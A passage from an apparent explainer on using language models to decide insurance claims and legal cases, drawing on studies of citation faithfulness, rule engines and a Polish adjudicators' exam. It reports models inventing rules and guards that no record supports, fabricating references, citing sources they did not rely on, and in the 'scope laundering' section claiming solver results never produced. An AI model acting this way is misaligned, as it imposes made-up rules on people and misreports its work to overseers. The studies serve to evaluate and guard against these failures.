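Access to the law doesn't prevent these faults. Most of the legal agents that Zhou and colleagues tested could search Chinese statutes and look up the exact text of an article. The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro with ReAct (a procedure that alternates reasoning with tool calls), still made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs, and at least one error of substantive law or its application in 87.9%.

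Those figures cover more than bad citations. The benchmark includes 27 kinds of error, such as invented case facts and misused tools, and a single error of any kind counts against a run. A model also marked the runs, and its decisions matched those of legal experts 86.9% of the time. Because each run involved many decisions, false alarms may have raised the totals.

The errors also tended to occur together. Agents that got a deadline wrong also got the route of appeal wrong 2.8 times as often as if the errors were independent. A reviewer who finds a misread deadline should therefore recheck whatever depends on it.

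### Deleting references that are not in the source

Piccioli and colleagues show that a simple check for existence can work well. In their records of Italian tax judgments, the model listed the legal references relevant to each issue, and code deleted any it couldn't find in the judgment. The code first searched for the reference as the model had written it. If that failed, it converted the reference to a standard identifier and compared it with those of all the references in the judgment. As a last resort, it searched for the reference's number with its year within 100 characters.

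Two experts in tax law checked the results for 50 judgments. Of the model's 264 references, 31 were fabricated. The code removed 29 of these and 7 of the 233 valid ones, which lowered the share of fabricated references from 11.7% to 0.9%.

Most of the fabrications were general legal principles, such as proportionality, which have no number to look up. The experts rejected 20 of the 29 principles the model listed, compared with 11 of its 235 other references. In 12 of those 20 cases, the words appeared in the judgment but were not a recognised principle. The code therefore kept a principle only if it appeared both in the judgment and on a list of 182 that the experts compiled. An insurer could likewise reject any reference to "general insurance principles" that is not supported by a clause.

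Both fabricated references that survived were to court decisions. Their numbers and years matched figures in the judgment, but the model had named the wrong court. The same could happen if the insurer's home and car policies both had a clause 7.2, so the identifier should include the policy's name and edition. Each row should also hold only one rule, because the Italian code kept an entry with several references if it found any one of them.

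The experts thought that about 27% of the remaining references, though real, had no bearing on the issue. The model had also missed between 19% and 30% of the references the experts listed themselves, and deleting bad references can't fix those omissions. The model's task was also easier than choosing rules for a new claim, because the court had already chosen the rules.

### Rules that no text contains

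A model may also act on a rule it assumes exists, without citing a source. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, studied this with a simple board game. They gave models the records of 12 games, with every move marked legal, and a menu of four "guards", pieces of code that check or alter play. One guard blocked any "special-rule violation". The records contained no violations, so there was no reason to add it.

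In some sets of records, a few games happened to repeat a square. Five models ran 12 times each on these sets and added the special-rule guard in 15 of the 60 runs. One model's stated reason was that "a cell cannot be played twice". The game had no such rule, but many familiar board games restrict repeated moves or occupied squares. The models never added the guard in 60 runs without repeated squares, or in 180 runs where the records contained patterns that don't resemble a common rule, such as moves along a diagonal.

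The researchers then added a short note to the records, saying that a move marked legal broke no rule of the game and that there were "no hidden or additional rules". With the note, none of 60 runs produced the invented rule. The original instruction had told the models that they were looking at "failing games" and asked them to remove the failures. When a neutral version asked which guards the records justified, again none of 60 runs produced the invented rule.

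In insurance, the neutral instruction would be "Which clauses apply to this claim?" rather than "Which clause has the claimant breached?", which assumes a breach.

The note is harder to transfer. It told the models that every move marked legal was legal, which nearly gives away the answer, and an insurer has no such marks for an undecided claim. A statement that the policy contains all the rules may also be false, since insurance law can override a policy. The prompt could instead restrict the model to the supplied clauses and let it report that another rule may be needed, but not state what that rule is.

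The results also depend heavily on one model. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 inventions, and two of the five models produced none. With only 60 runs, a model that produced none could still have a true rate of up to about 6%.

When models worked in repeated rounds and could only add guards, the invented rule had entered 11 of 60 trials by the fourth round, even with a neutral instruction. In separate trials whose records included real errors, the researchers required the model to cite a game in which the guard would have prevented a failure, and code checked the citation. The special-rule guard never passed this check, while the two guards that fixed real errors passed it in all 60 trials. A claims workflow can likewise reject any rule that lacks a valid clause number and a matching quotation.

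### Misread clauses and missing exceptions

A clause can pass that check and still mislead. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of error in reading regulations. In the cellar policy, a model could change 30 days to 20 days (a threshold error) or to 30 weeks (a unit error). It could also apply the limit only to flood claims (scope), weaken "must" to "should" (level of obligation), or ignore the exception for hospital days (condition).

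Code can check numbers and units against the quoted clause. Errors of scope, obligation and condition are harder to catch because they usually come from misunderstanding how the parts of a clause fit together.

Quoting the clause helps only if the quotation is long enough. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that quotes a rule that a loan contract is formed when the lender provides the loan, but omits that this applies "between natural persons", meaning individuals, not companies. Checking for an exact match would not catch this omission, so the rule list should store the whole clause next to the operative words.

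Leaving out an exception is harder to detect, because the answer may contain no wrong statement. Zhou and colleagues count an omission only if the exception could change the outcome, so a reviewer need not object to every proviso that a short answer skips. The hospital exception counts, because the claim is late without it. A program can require the model to mark every exception in the relevant sections as applicable, inapplicable or undecidable from the facts. The model may still mark one wrongly, but the reviewer will at least see the exception.

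### Converting regulations into structured rules

An insurer that handles thousands of claims may not want a model to reread the policy for each one. It could convert the policy once into structured entries, with separate fields for each rule's conditions, exceptions and definitions. People can review these entries before anyone uses them, and code can apply them. But if the conversion drops the hospital exception, every claimant who has been in hospital is affected.

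*De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026) converted US and European regulations into structured records. For each section, a model recorded the title, dates and definitions, then split each rule into fields that included its conditions, exceptions and exact wording. A second model scored the result on 19 criteria. If the average for one part of the record was below 90%, the first model tried again, up to three times. Getting the dates and definitions right first matters because an error in one carries over, unnoticed, into every rule that uses it.

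One of their examples comes from a US regulation on the security of health records. It lets organisations choose their security measures but requires them to consider their size, technical infrastructure and the cost. The first version reduced this to a requirement to "implement security measures" and classed the rule as a "clarification". The second model scored it 55%. After one repair, the label mentioned the factors, the class had changed, and the score was 90%, which was enough to pass.

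The repaired entry still wrongly lists size, infrastructure and cost as "conditions", although the regulation gives them as factors to weigh. This would matter in a staged workflow, because a program could not sensibly mark "costs of security measures" as met or not met.

This example is a reason to be cautious about the scores, which were all high. On a US financial law, the four models averaged about 4.65 out of 5 for individual rules and 4.96 for titles, dates and similar details. The second model found no invented content in any of their output. No human experts checked the scores, so they don't measure how often the rules were legally correct. The hardest parts, according to the scores, were conditions, numerical thresholds and nested exceptions, which decide the cellar case.

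Other conversion projects had related problems. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) had models translate statutes for a system that represents legal rules as code. The models sometimes failed to separate general rules from their subrules, oversimplified some provisions and added unwarranted inferences to others. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports missing cross-references, conditions and exceptions, as well as flattened hierarchies. In a flattened version of the cellar policy, clause 7.2 might become a separate rule about hospital days that no longer changes the 30-day limit.

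Running the converted rules as code exposes only some of these mistakes. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model from January 2024 translated short rules into a programming language. When it invented a function, the code didn't run, so the error was obvious. Three other translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong, and one contained a check that could never fail. The researchers noticed these errors only while preparing the paper. Newer models translate better, but the fact that a program runs is still not evidence that it states the rule correctly.

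Test cases with known answers are more useful. For the cellar policy, the insurer could test claims filed after 30 and 31 counted days, with and without a hospital stay, and for damage from groundwater and from a pipe. A version without clause 7.2 would wrongly classify the cellar owner's claim as late. Keeping the original wording beside each structured entry also lets a reviewer check a surprising result against the policy.

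### Citations that the model did not rely on

A letter that correctly cites clause 9.3 may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the question. The paper distinguishes correct citations, which support the statement, from faithful ones, which reflect sources the model actually used. It calls attaching a source to an answer that the model reached from its existing beliefs "post-rationalization", and reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

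Wallat and colleagues devised a test for this, and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated it with a better control. A model received a question and five passages, and had to end every sentence of its answer with one citation. Code then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from one of those sentences, added them to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the same prompt again. If the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage, the citation had followed the planted words.

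In one case, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

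The table shows how often this happened on four sets of questions, for Qwen2.5-7B and for three search agents that other researchers had trained from it:

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
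| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Across the three Wikipedia sets, Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation for 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight. The rate was much lower on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether the type of text or the longer answers caused the difference.

Some citations might have moved without the planted words, so the rate that matters is a difference:

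Effect of planting = P(cites the altered passage | words planted) − P(cites that passage | no words planted)

In the main test, the second term is zero by design. Without the four words, the prompt is identical to the original, and the software always chose the most probable next token, so the model repeats its first answer, which did not cite that passage.

Another version of the test shows why the control is needed. The researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence, then counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the answer. Qwen2.5-7B cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, but it had cited the same passage in 100% of cases before the change, because the researchers chose passages on that basis. Wallat and colleagues did not subtract a control from their rates, so their 57% is not directly comparable with the figures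 in the table.

The three agents were trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded when software confirmed that their final answer was correct. The reward did not depend on citations, so they were not penalised for citing the wrong passage. None of the agents was reliably better than Qwen2.5-7B, and R-Search was worse on RAGTruth by a statistically significant 3.0 points. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but it could have missed smaller improvements. It also gave the agents a fixed set of passages instead of letting them search, so their citations might be more faithful in normal use.

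A citation may also move because the cartoon summary, once the words are added, does contain part of the answer, and the prompt limited the model to answering from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it explains the result. The test shows that wording can determine which source a model cites. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the article about Ledger the first time, and a citation that doesn't move may still be unfaithful.

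### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with either a document that contained the answer or an irrelevant one. The prompt told it to cite the document only if it used it. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other, one location at a time. They then measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence with a full stop.

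Many components affected the choice, and much of it seemed to depend on matching names. An early layer's processing of "Uganda" in the document affected how the model represented the same word in the question. Although the question was worded identically in both runs, swapping the activations at that word between them was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, although the researchers had expected it to be central.

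Strengthening the components that favoured citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. This suggests that answering and citing can depend on partly separate processes in the model. However, the experiment covered one small model and short factual questions, and it located the components but didn't trace how they connect. If insurance models work similarly, they might cite a clause about hospital cash benefits just because both the clause and the file mention a hospital.

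Changing a cited rule tests more directly whether the verdict depends on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies this test to legal decisions by altering the authority the model cites and checking whether the verdict changes. An insurer could remove clause 9.3 from the rule list and run the cellar claim again. With no groundwater exclusion, the model should approve payment. If it still refuses, its verdict did not depend on clause 9.3.

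## Deriving the conclusion from facts and rules

The concluding step is to judge each condition from the case record, then combine the judgements into "accept", "reject" or "undecidable". Judging a condition means deciding whether the facts fit the policy's words, so it usually needs a model or a person. Combining the judgements takes only logic and arithmetic, so ordinary code can do it.

### The cellar claim as a formula

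Under clause 2.1, the insurer pays for water damage if the owner claims in time and no exclusion applies. The rule list has one exclusion, for groundwater. If W stands for "water damaged the property", T for "the owner claimed in time" and G for "groundwater caused the damage", the rule is:

Pay = W and T and (not G)

The groundwater exclusion defeats a claim that is otherwise good, so it appears as a condition with "not" in front of it. The hospital exception changes how the insurer counts the days, so it belongs inside T:

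T = (days elapsed − days in hospital ≤ 30)

Listing the hospital stay as a separate condition for payment would be a mistake, because a healthy owner who filed after ten days would not meet it.

The model judges from the record that W and G are true. Code calculates that 44 − 40 = 4, so T is also true. The formula becomes "true and true and (not true)", which is false, so the insurer rejects the claim.

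The formula also determines which reasons the letter may give. Only a false part of the formula can be a ground for rejection, and here the only false part is "not G". T came out true, so lateness is not a ground, even though 44 is more than 30 and the verdict would be the same. A program can enforce this by storing one fixed sentence for each condition and printing only those for conditions that failed. A model that writes the letter freely can still add that the claim was late.

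Some conditions will be undecidable. One way to handle them is to score "true" as 1, "false" as 0 and "undecidable" as ½. Then "and" takes the lowest score, "or" takes the highest, and "not" subtracts the score from 1. For a cellar that water has certainly damaged, this gives:

| Claimed in time? | Groundwater? | Verdict | Ground, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reject | Groundwater |
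| Yes | No | Accept | |
| No | Yes | Reject | Lateness and groundwater |
| Undecidable | Yes | Reject | Groundwater |
| Undecidable | No | Undecidable | Hospital dates |
| Yes | Undecidable | Undecidable | Cause of the damage |

In the fourth row, the insurer can reject the claim without the hospital dates, but it can't cite lateness.

A missing fact doesn't always prevent us from deciding whether a condition is met. The cellar claim is on time if at least 14 of the 44 days were hospital days. The stay began on 2 March, so the claim is on time if the owner was discharged on or after 15 March. A nurse's note that places the owner on the ward on 20 March would be enough to establish this, even without the exact discharge date.

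The law may also settle what happens when a fact stays unknown. If the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, the insurer pays for a flood whose cause is unknown. This rule should also be in the rule list and the formula. Otherwise the model may make its own assumption about who has to prove what.

### Asking a model to do the logic

*Chain of Logic* shows a model one worked example that uses a different rule, then has it apply the new rule in a single response. The model labels the rule's conditions with letters, writes the formula that connects them, answers each condition as a separate question and puts the answers into the formula.

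Under one of the test rules, a US state's courts can hear a case if the defendant lives in the state (A), or if the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state (B) and the claim arises from those contacts (C). The formula is A or (B and C). In one test case, Dustin lives in Arizona and repairs computers in several states, including Oregon. He has a car crash in Oregon on his way to a job in Washington. GPT-3.5's output was "false or (true and true)", which evaluates to true, so the Oregon court could hear the case.

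Across four models from 2023 and earlier, the method averaged 79.3% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for chain of thought and 75.4% for prompting with the question alone. GPT-3.5 improved most over the question alone, from 76.3% to 87.0%, while the other three models gained between 0.4 and 2.3 points.

The method addresses conclusions that don't follow from the model's own findings. With a different prompt, GPT-4 correctly found that a defendant lived in the state, which is enough under condition A, but still gave the wrong verdict. Writing out the formula makes this mistake easy to see.

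The formula doesn't settle how to read a condition. GPT-3.5's answer with ordinary chain of thought was that the court could not hear Dustin's case, because the crash had nothing to do with his repair business. With the formula, the model marked C as true because the crash happened in Oregon. The two responses rest on different readings of "arises from", but the logic is valid in both.

All the steps also share one context, so this is still a single-step answer. A model already biased towards a verdict can generate answers to A, B and C that support it.

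### Handing the logic to code

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether code does the last step better. They ran 11 models, including GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on three yes-or-no tasks of 94 cases each. The models decided whether a piece of evidence was hearsay, whether a scientific text described applying a given method to a given task, and whether a statement about who could join a clinical trial followed from the trial's criteria.

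The researchers wrote the conditions and the rule for each task in advance. A model picked out the relevant items in the text and judged each condition, giving a justification for each. A rule engine, a program that applies logical rules to recorded facts, then produced the verdict.

*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) illustrates this with a hearsay case. The evidence offered to prove that Martin punched James is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked if he had. The model judges that the nod was a statement, that Martin made it out of court, that it asserted he punched James, and that it is offered to prove he did. All the conditions hold, so the engine returns "hearsay".

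The full US rule exempts a party's own statement when the opposing side uses it against them, which would cover the nod if Martin were the defendant. The formula omits this exemption, but an engine would apply the formula just as consistently as if it were complete.

The main measure was F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of "yes" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the method finds. Of the 94 hearsay cases, 41 really are hearsay. If a method labels 50 cases as hearsay and is right about 35 of them, its precision is 35/50 = 70% and its recall is 35/41 = 85%. Then

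F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 77%

F1 gives no credit for correct "no" verdicts, so it can change much more than accuracy does. The averages over all models and tasks were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged extraction, rule engine decides | 79.4% | 84.7% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| A few solved examples, then the case | 85.3% | 69.0% | 75.2% | 78.4% |
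| Chain of thought | 85.7% | 68.2% | 74.1% | 77.6% |
| Staged extraction, model decides | 77.7% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |

The rule engine beat the examples-only prompt by 4.6 points on F1 but by only 1.6 points on accuracy, or one or two cases in 94. The larger effect was on the kind of mistake, as the staged method found many more of the true "yes" cases but also gave more false ones. If "yes" means the insurer pays, the insurer would pay more valid claims and more invalid ones. If "yes" means an exclusion applies, it would wrongly refuse more people. An insurer therefore needs to know which error its formula makes more often.

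When a model drew the conclusion from the same kind of extracted conditions, it did worse than a model given only a few examples. Sadowski and Chudziak had thought that a model might correct weak extractions if it was given all the conditions together, but it apparently made new mistakes instead. Workflows that split a case into steps and then let a model decide freely at the end may have the same problem.

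The size of the effect depended heavily on the task. The average F1 scores were:

| Task | Rule engine decides | Model decides | Examples only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 74.5% | 54.6% | 70.8% | 66.0% |
| Scientific methods | 88.9% | 80.4% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| Hearsay | 75.9% | 75.2% | 73.2% | 76.4% |

The clinical result is weaker evidence for formal logic than it looks, because the task required hardly any. Its decisive condition is whether the statement follows from the criteria, which is almost the verdict itself, so the engine mostly passed on the model's own judgement. The 20-point gap therefore suggests that models often gave a final answer that went against that judgement. DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 55.9% to 8.2%, about what a model would score by finding two of the 47 true "yes" cases and missing the rest. That is a good reason not to let the model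 give the final answer, but it doesn't show that code is better at combining several conditions.

On hearsay, the engine made almost no difference, and chain of thought scored slightly higher. Sadowski and Chudziak attribute this to the conditions being hard to judge, since an engine can't correct a wrong judgement. The method also needed a capable model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 10.8 points higher with it than with examples only, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 6.1 points lower.

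The statistical evidence for the gain is weaker than the overall p-value makes it look. The gain over the examples-only condition was significant (p = 0.007) across 33 paired comparisons, one for each of 11 models on each of three tasks. But all 11 models answered the same 94 cases in each task, so the study has 282 different cases. If one task's cases happened to suit the engine, all 11 scores on that task would rise together. When the tasks were tested separately, the gain was significant only for the scientific-methods task.

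The study also didn't measure fabricated reasons, because the researchers scored the models' verdicts and not the justifications they wrote for each condition. Each rule needed all its conditions to hold, so one "false" was enough for a "no", even if the model had marked the wrong condition false. A workflow that misread the hospital dates would reject the cellar claim for lateness as well as groundwater, and its verdict would still be correct under this kind of scoring.

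None of the rules had a third outcome for missing information either. The engine returned "yes" only when the model had asserted every condition, so a missing fact had the same effect as a failed condition. Gaps were handled the same way in the clinical data, where one statement mentioned a gene mutation that did not appear in the criteria and the right answer was "contradiction". An insurer that copied this design would treat a claim as late because a hospital letter had been lost.

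The approach needs a rule that settles the case. Sadowski and Chudziak also tried it on diagnosing respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses. The approach scored an F1 of 14.5%, compared with 97.9% for using examples only.

### Paired opposite conditions

A model that expects a certain verdict may look only for conditions that support it. In both studies, Sadowski and Chudziak tried to counter this by making the model judge opposite conditions, such as "the statement was made in court" and "the statement was made out of court".

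In the 2025 study, which used only the hearsay task, this raised o1's F1 from 78.4% to 92.9%. The paper also reports a rise from 73.0% to 86.7% for o3-mini, but the precision and recall it gives for the higher score result in an F1 of 80.0%. Llama 3.3 improved too, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3 did slightly worse.

In the 2026 study, adding the pairs instead lowered the rule engine's average F1 from 79.8% to 74.8%, with the largest drop on clinical trials, from 74.5% to 64.1%. Even o3, which comes from the same family as the models that had gained most, saw its F1 on hearsay fall from 84.8% to 79.1%. Most of the loss was in recall, so the models were missing more true "yes" cases. When the model drew the conclusion itself, the pairs raised the average F1 from 70.1% to 72.5%.

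Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that newer models have less confirmation bias, so the extra judgements mainly add chances for error. They did not test either part of that explanation separately.

Pairs may be more useful for finding contradictions. A claims model could judge both "groundwater caused the damage" and "something other than groundwater caused the damage". If it marked both true or both false, the program would send the question back instead of applying the formula. Neither study reported how often the paired answers contradicted each other.

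### Reasoning, rules and code compared

Legal citation mostly tests rule-following, because its hundreds of pages of formatting rules leave little room for interpretation. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) gave six models accurate details of a legal source and asked for a citation in the format of the *Bluebook*, the standard US manual. Every character and typeface had to be right, and the models averaged 42.6%.

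In the staged version, a model sorted the details into labelled fields, such as the case name, court and year, and code assembled the citation. The average rose to 75.0%, and the best was 85.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model on its own, rose from 22.7% to 77.0% with the engine. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model without the engine, scored 51.3%.

In the study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.2% unaided and 47.5% with its reasoning mode on. With reasoning off but the relevant rules in the prompt, it scored 63.1%. Using the engine, also with reasoning off, nearly doubled the unaided score. Including the rules therefore helped much more than extra reasoning, but the model still applied them wrongly in more than a third of the tasks.

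The comparison doesn't fully isolate the engine's effect, because the staged prompt also contained a form to fill in and between two and nine worked examples. Part of the gain also came from code applying small capitals consistently, which matters for a law journal but has no equivalent in an insurance claim.

When Dahl and Martínez gave the code correctly filled fields, it produced the right citation every time, and it scored 98.2% on 228 new sources. Nearly all the full workflow's errors must therefore have come from the model misreading the source details. A claims workflow can be checked the same way, by running its formula on case records that people have filled in correctly. Any wrong verdict then points to a mistake in the formula, and the other errors come from extraction or from judging the conditions.

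### When a model writes the formula

In both of those projects, people wrote the rules as code beforehand. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had models write the logic for each case, and got the opposite result. Five models read clauses from real confidentiality agreements and decided whether a statement followed from the clause, contradicted it, or did neither. Each model translated the text into formal logic. The model and a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then each classified the case from that translation.

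All five models classified the cases more accurately themselves than the solver did using their translations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0%, and the solver scored 74.5% on its translations. For the other models, the gap ranged from 5.0 to 20.8 points. The researchers had relabelled the cases according to strict logic, which should have favoured the solver, so its lower scores point to bad translations. Some translations left out an assumption the argument needed, some added one the clause did not support, and some of the code did not run.

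In one example, a clause required each party to return all materials on request, and the question was whether the recipient could keep some confidential information afterwards. The model's translation included permissions and continuing obligations that appear nowhere in the clause. A solver will apply these invented rules without making any logical error.

The prompt told the models to classify each case by running the solver. Their accuracy was higher, but they often reported a definite result that the solver did not produce when the researchers ran the code. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen if invalid inputs are left out. A rejection letter that attributes the decision to a calculation nobody ran would be an especially persuasive fabricated justification. The program should run the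 code and insert the result, so that the model never has to report it.

The two sets of findings are compatible because using code to decide cases works well when someone has checked the formula, and poorly when a model improvises one for each case. For an insurer, checking is worth the effort because one policy covers thousands of claims.

Wang and colleagues also offer a stricter test for "undecidable". In the cellar case, the insurer would accept if the record and the policy made refusal logically impossible, and reject if they made payment impossible. Any other claim would be undecidable. Many ordinary legal inferences fail this test. For example, a clause that limits information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed" does not strictly imply a limit to the purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose. Of 400 cases the researchers relabelled, 71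 moved from "follows" to "neither" for reasons like this.

They propose having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle such a case, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For a cellar file without an engineer's report, the lawyer might be asked whether to assume that water in a cellar during a wet month is groundwater. The lawyer would then make that assumption openly or decline to.

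### Criminal law and sentencing

Criminal law involves a range of outcomes as well as a yes-or-no question. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes LexGuard, a system that turns statutes and judicial interpretations into conditions a solver can check. Each article applies only under certain conditions, and each clause within it adds others, such as intent, harm, causation and any exceptions. If the conditions are met, the result is an offence, a liability or a range of penalties.

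Two models then read the same account of the case, one as prosecutor and one as defence, and separately extract facts and propose statutes. The solver checks which statutes apply and whether the combined claims are consistent, and a model acting as judge returns the decision. Each side is designed to favour one verdict, so the system relies on each to supply what the other omits. In the cellar case, a model arguing for the owner would have a strong incentive to find the hospital letter, but if both sides missed it, the solver could not take it into account.

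Sentencing also shows the limits of logic. If the law allows three to ten years, code can reject a proposed sentence of 12 years, but it can't derive a sentence of seven from the formula unless the law also specifies how to choose within the range. Without such a rule, a model can still give reasons for choosing seven, but no one can check them by calculation.

### Words that code cannot settle

Legal scholars use the term "open texture" for words whose boundaries are unclear until someone applies them to a case. Suppose the policy also required the owner to take "reasonable steps to limit the damage". The owner entered hospital the day after the flood and asked nobody to pump out the cellar. A model that leans towards rejection could mark the condition "not met" because water stood in the cellar for weeks, while one that leans towards payment could mark it "met" because a patient in hospital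 could do very little. Both would cite true facts and a real clause, and code would then derive opposite verdicts from their answers without a logical error.

Even when a formula derives the verdict, a model that has committed to an answer in advance can still judge a condition so that the formula produces that answer. The resulting justification may be harder to challenge than a single-step answer, because the formula around that judgement is correct.

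The cellar verdict depends on such a word, since the policy doesn't define "groundwater". Water from a broken main under the house could also have risen through the floor. Groundwater is the more natural reading of the engineer's words, but it is still an interpretation, so the letter should quote those words together with the exclusion. The owner can then dispute whether the exclusion covers what the engineer described.

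People disagree about such steps too. The two annotators in the contract study gave the same label 81.0% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether the clause contained enough information to support the statement. Models may also be easier to sway when a condition is vague, though Chun and Elkins's results on emotional stories are only weak evidence of this.

Before any claims arrive, a person can replace a vague condition with factual questions. For "reasonable steps", these might be whether the owner knew about the water, could contact someone, and did so. This leaves the model less room to choose, but it also changes the rule. A list of questions can't cover every case, so an owner who did something sensible that isn't on the list would fail the condition.

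Judging the condition in an isolated context removes the suggested verdict, but the wording may still reveal what depends on the answer. A model can infer from the word "exclusion" that a "yes" means refusal. One way to check for this is to reverse the consequence, by having the model judge the same engineer's report under a policy that excludes groundwater and under an invented policy that covers only groundwater. Whether the water was groundwater doesn't depend on the policy, so different answers would suggest that the verdict had influenced the judgement.

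If the meaning of a word is still unsettled after these steps, the model should return "undecidable" and record why. Without the reason, a missing hospital date and a dispute over "reasonable" would look the same in the output, although the first requires a letter from the hospital and the second requires a decision by someone with the authority to make it.

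## A complete workflow tested on a Polish adjudicators' exam

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, combined most of these steps in one workflow and tested it on a real legal exam. A model extracted the facts into fields, recorded the provisions behind each allegation and flagged what it could not decide, while code generated part of the text. The committee that grades human candidates then graded the resulting judgments.

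### The exam and the models

Poland's National Appeal Chamber (Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza) hears appeals from companies that think a public body broke the law in awarding a contract. The Chamber, which has 56 members, received a record 5,986 appeals in 2025, according to its annual report, *Informacja o działalności Krajowej Izby Odwoławczej w 2025 roku* (2026). The office that supports the Chamber initiated the study to find out how much of this work language models could help with.

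Candidates for the Chamber are lawyers with at least five years' experience. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes, then have 120 minutes to write a decision on a set case. Each part is worth 100 points, and candidates need at least 50 in each to reach the interview (Dziennik Ustaw, *Rozporządzenie Prezesa Rady Ministrów z dnia 22 lutego 2021 r*, 2021). People find the process hard too. In 2025, only six candidates qualified for the 13 places.

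Karp and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, an open Polish model with 11 billion parameters, on the exam's two written parts after the human candidates had finished. All three are 2025 models, well behind the best ones available now. The researchers applied the same time limits and submitted each model's first output uncorrected. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search past judgments, summaries of case law and a commentary on the procurement law.

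In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 scored 74 points and Bielik 70. Claude scored only 40, below the official pass mark, because a rate limit left 20 questions unanswered. The elaborate search had raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on past papers from 77.9% to 88.4%, but on the 2025 paper it raised accuracy only from 72% to 74%. In a later run, GPT-4.1 reached 84% with a simpler search of the statutes that included the answer options in the query. The committee pointed out that the questions were mainly about statutes, so the past judgments may have been a distraction.

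### Formal requirements as fields

An appeal must meet formal requirements before the Chamber considers its merits. The workflow prompted the model separately for facts such as the filing date, the fee paid, and whether the appellant had sent the public body a copy of the appeal, and stored each answer in a labelled field. GPT-4o corrected answers that had the wrong format. Bielik made so many formatting errors that GPT-4o converted all of Bielik's answers into fields, so Bielik's results partly depend on GPT-4o.

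The workflow inserted some answers into later prompts. It treated a contract as below the EU's value thresholds if the notice appeared in Poland's national bulletin, and as above them if it appeared in the EU's Official Journal. This affects the time limit and the fee, which for a service contract is 7,500 zloty below the thresholds and 15,000 above. A mistake about where the notice appeared could therefore make both of those fields wrong.

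For the deadline, the model supplied a start date, a number and a unit, such as 10 days. The workflow then calculated the end date under the Civil Code. In the exam case, the 10 days ended on Saturday 3 May, which moved the deadline to Monday 5 May. Code then assembled the formal assessment from sentences that the researchers had written for each combination of values. The model could choose a wrong value, but it could not add its own reasons to the formal assessment.

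### A record for each allegation

Before considering the merits, the workflow checked whether the public body had already accepted every allegation. If it had, the proceedings ended and the model wrote no reasons on the merits. Otherwise, the model listed the allegations and marked each as current, withdrawn or accepted. Only the current ones needed a decision.

These labels prevent a model from justifying a decision that nobody has to make, and such cases are common. Of the 5,240 appeals that panels dealt with in 2025, 23% ended because the appellant withdrew and another 17% because the public body accepted all the allegations.

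For each allegation, the model then filled in a record. In the exam case, a public body had rejected a company's bid because one document was incomplete. The official answers suggest a record along these lines:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Thesis | The public body should not have rejected the bid |
| Research question | Must a public body request a correction if its own statements led to the gap? |
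| Provisions | Article 107(2) of the procurement law, if the appellant cited it |
| Facts | The document was incomplete, and the public body had said its specifications could be updated |
| Decidable? | Yes |

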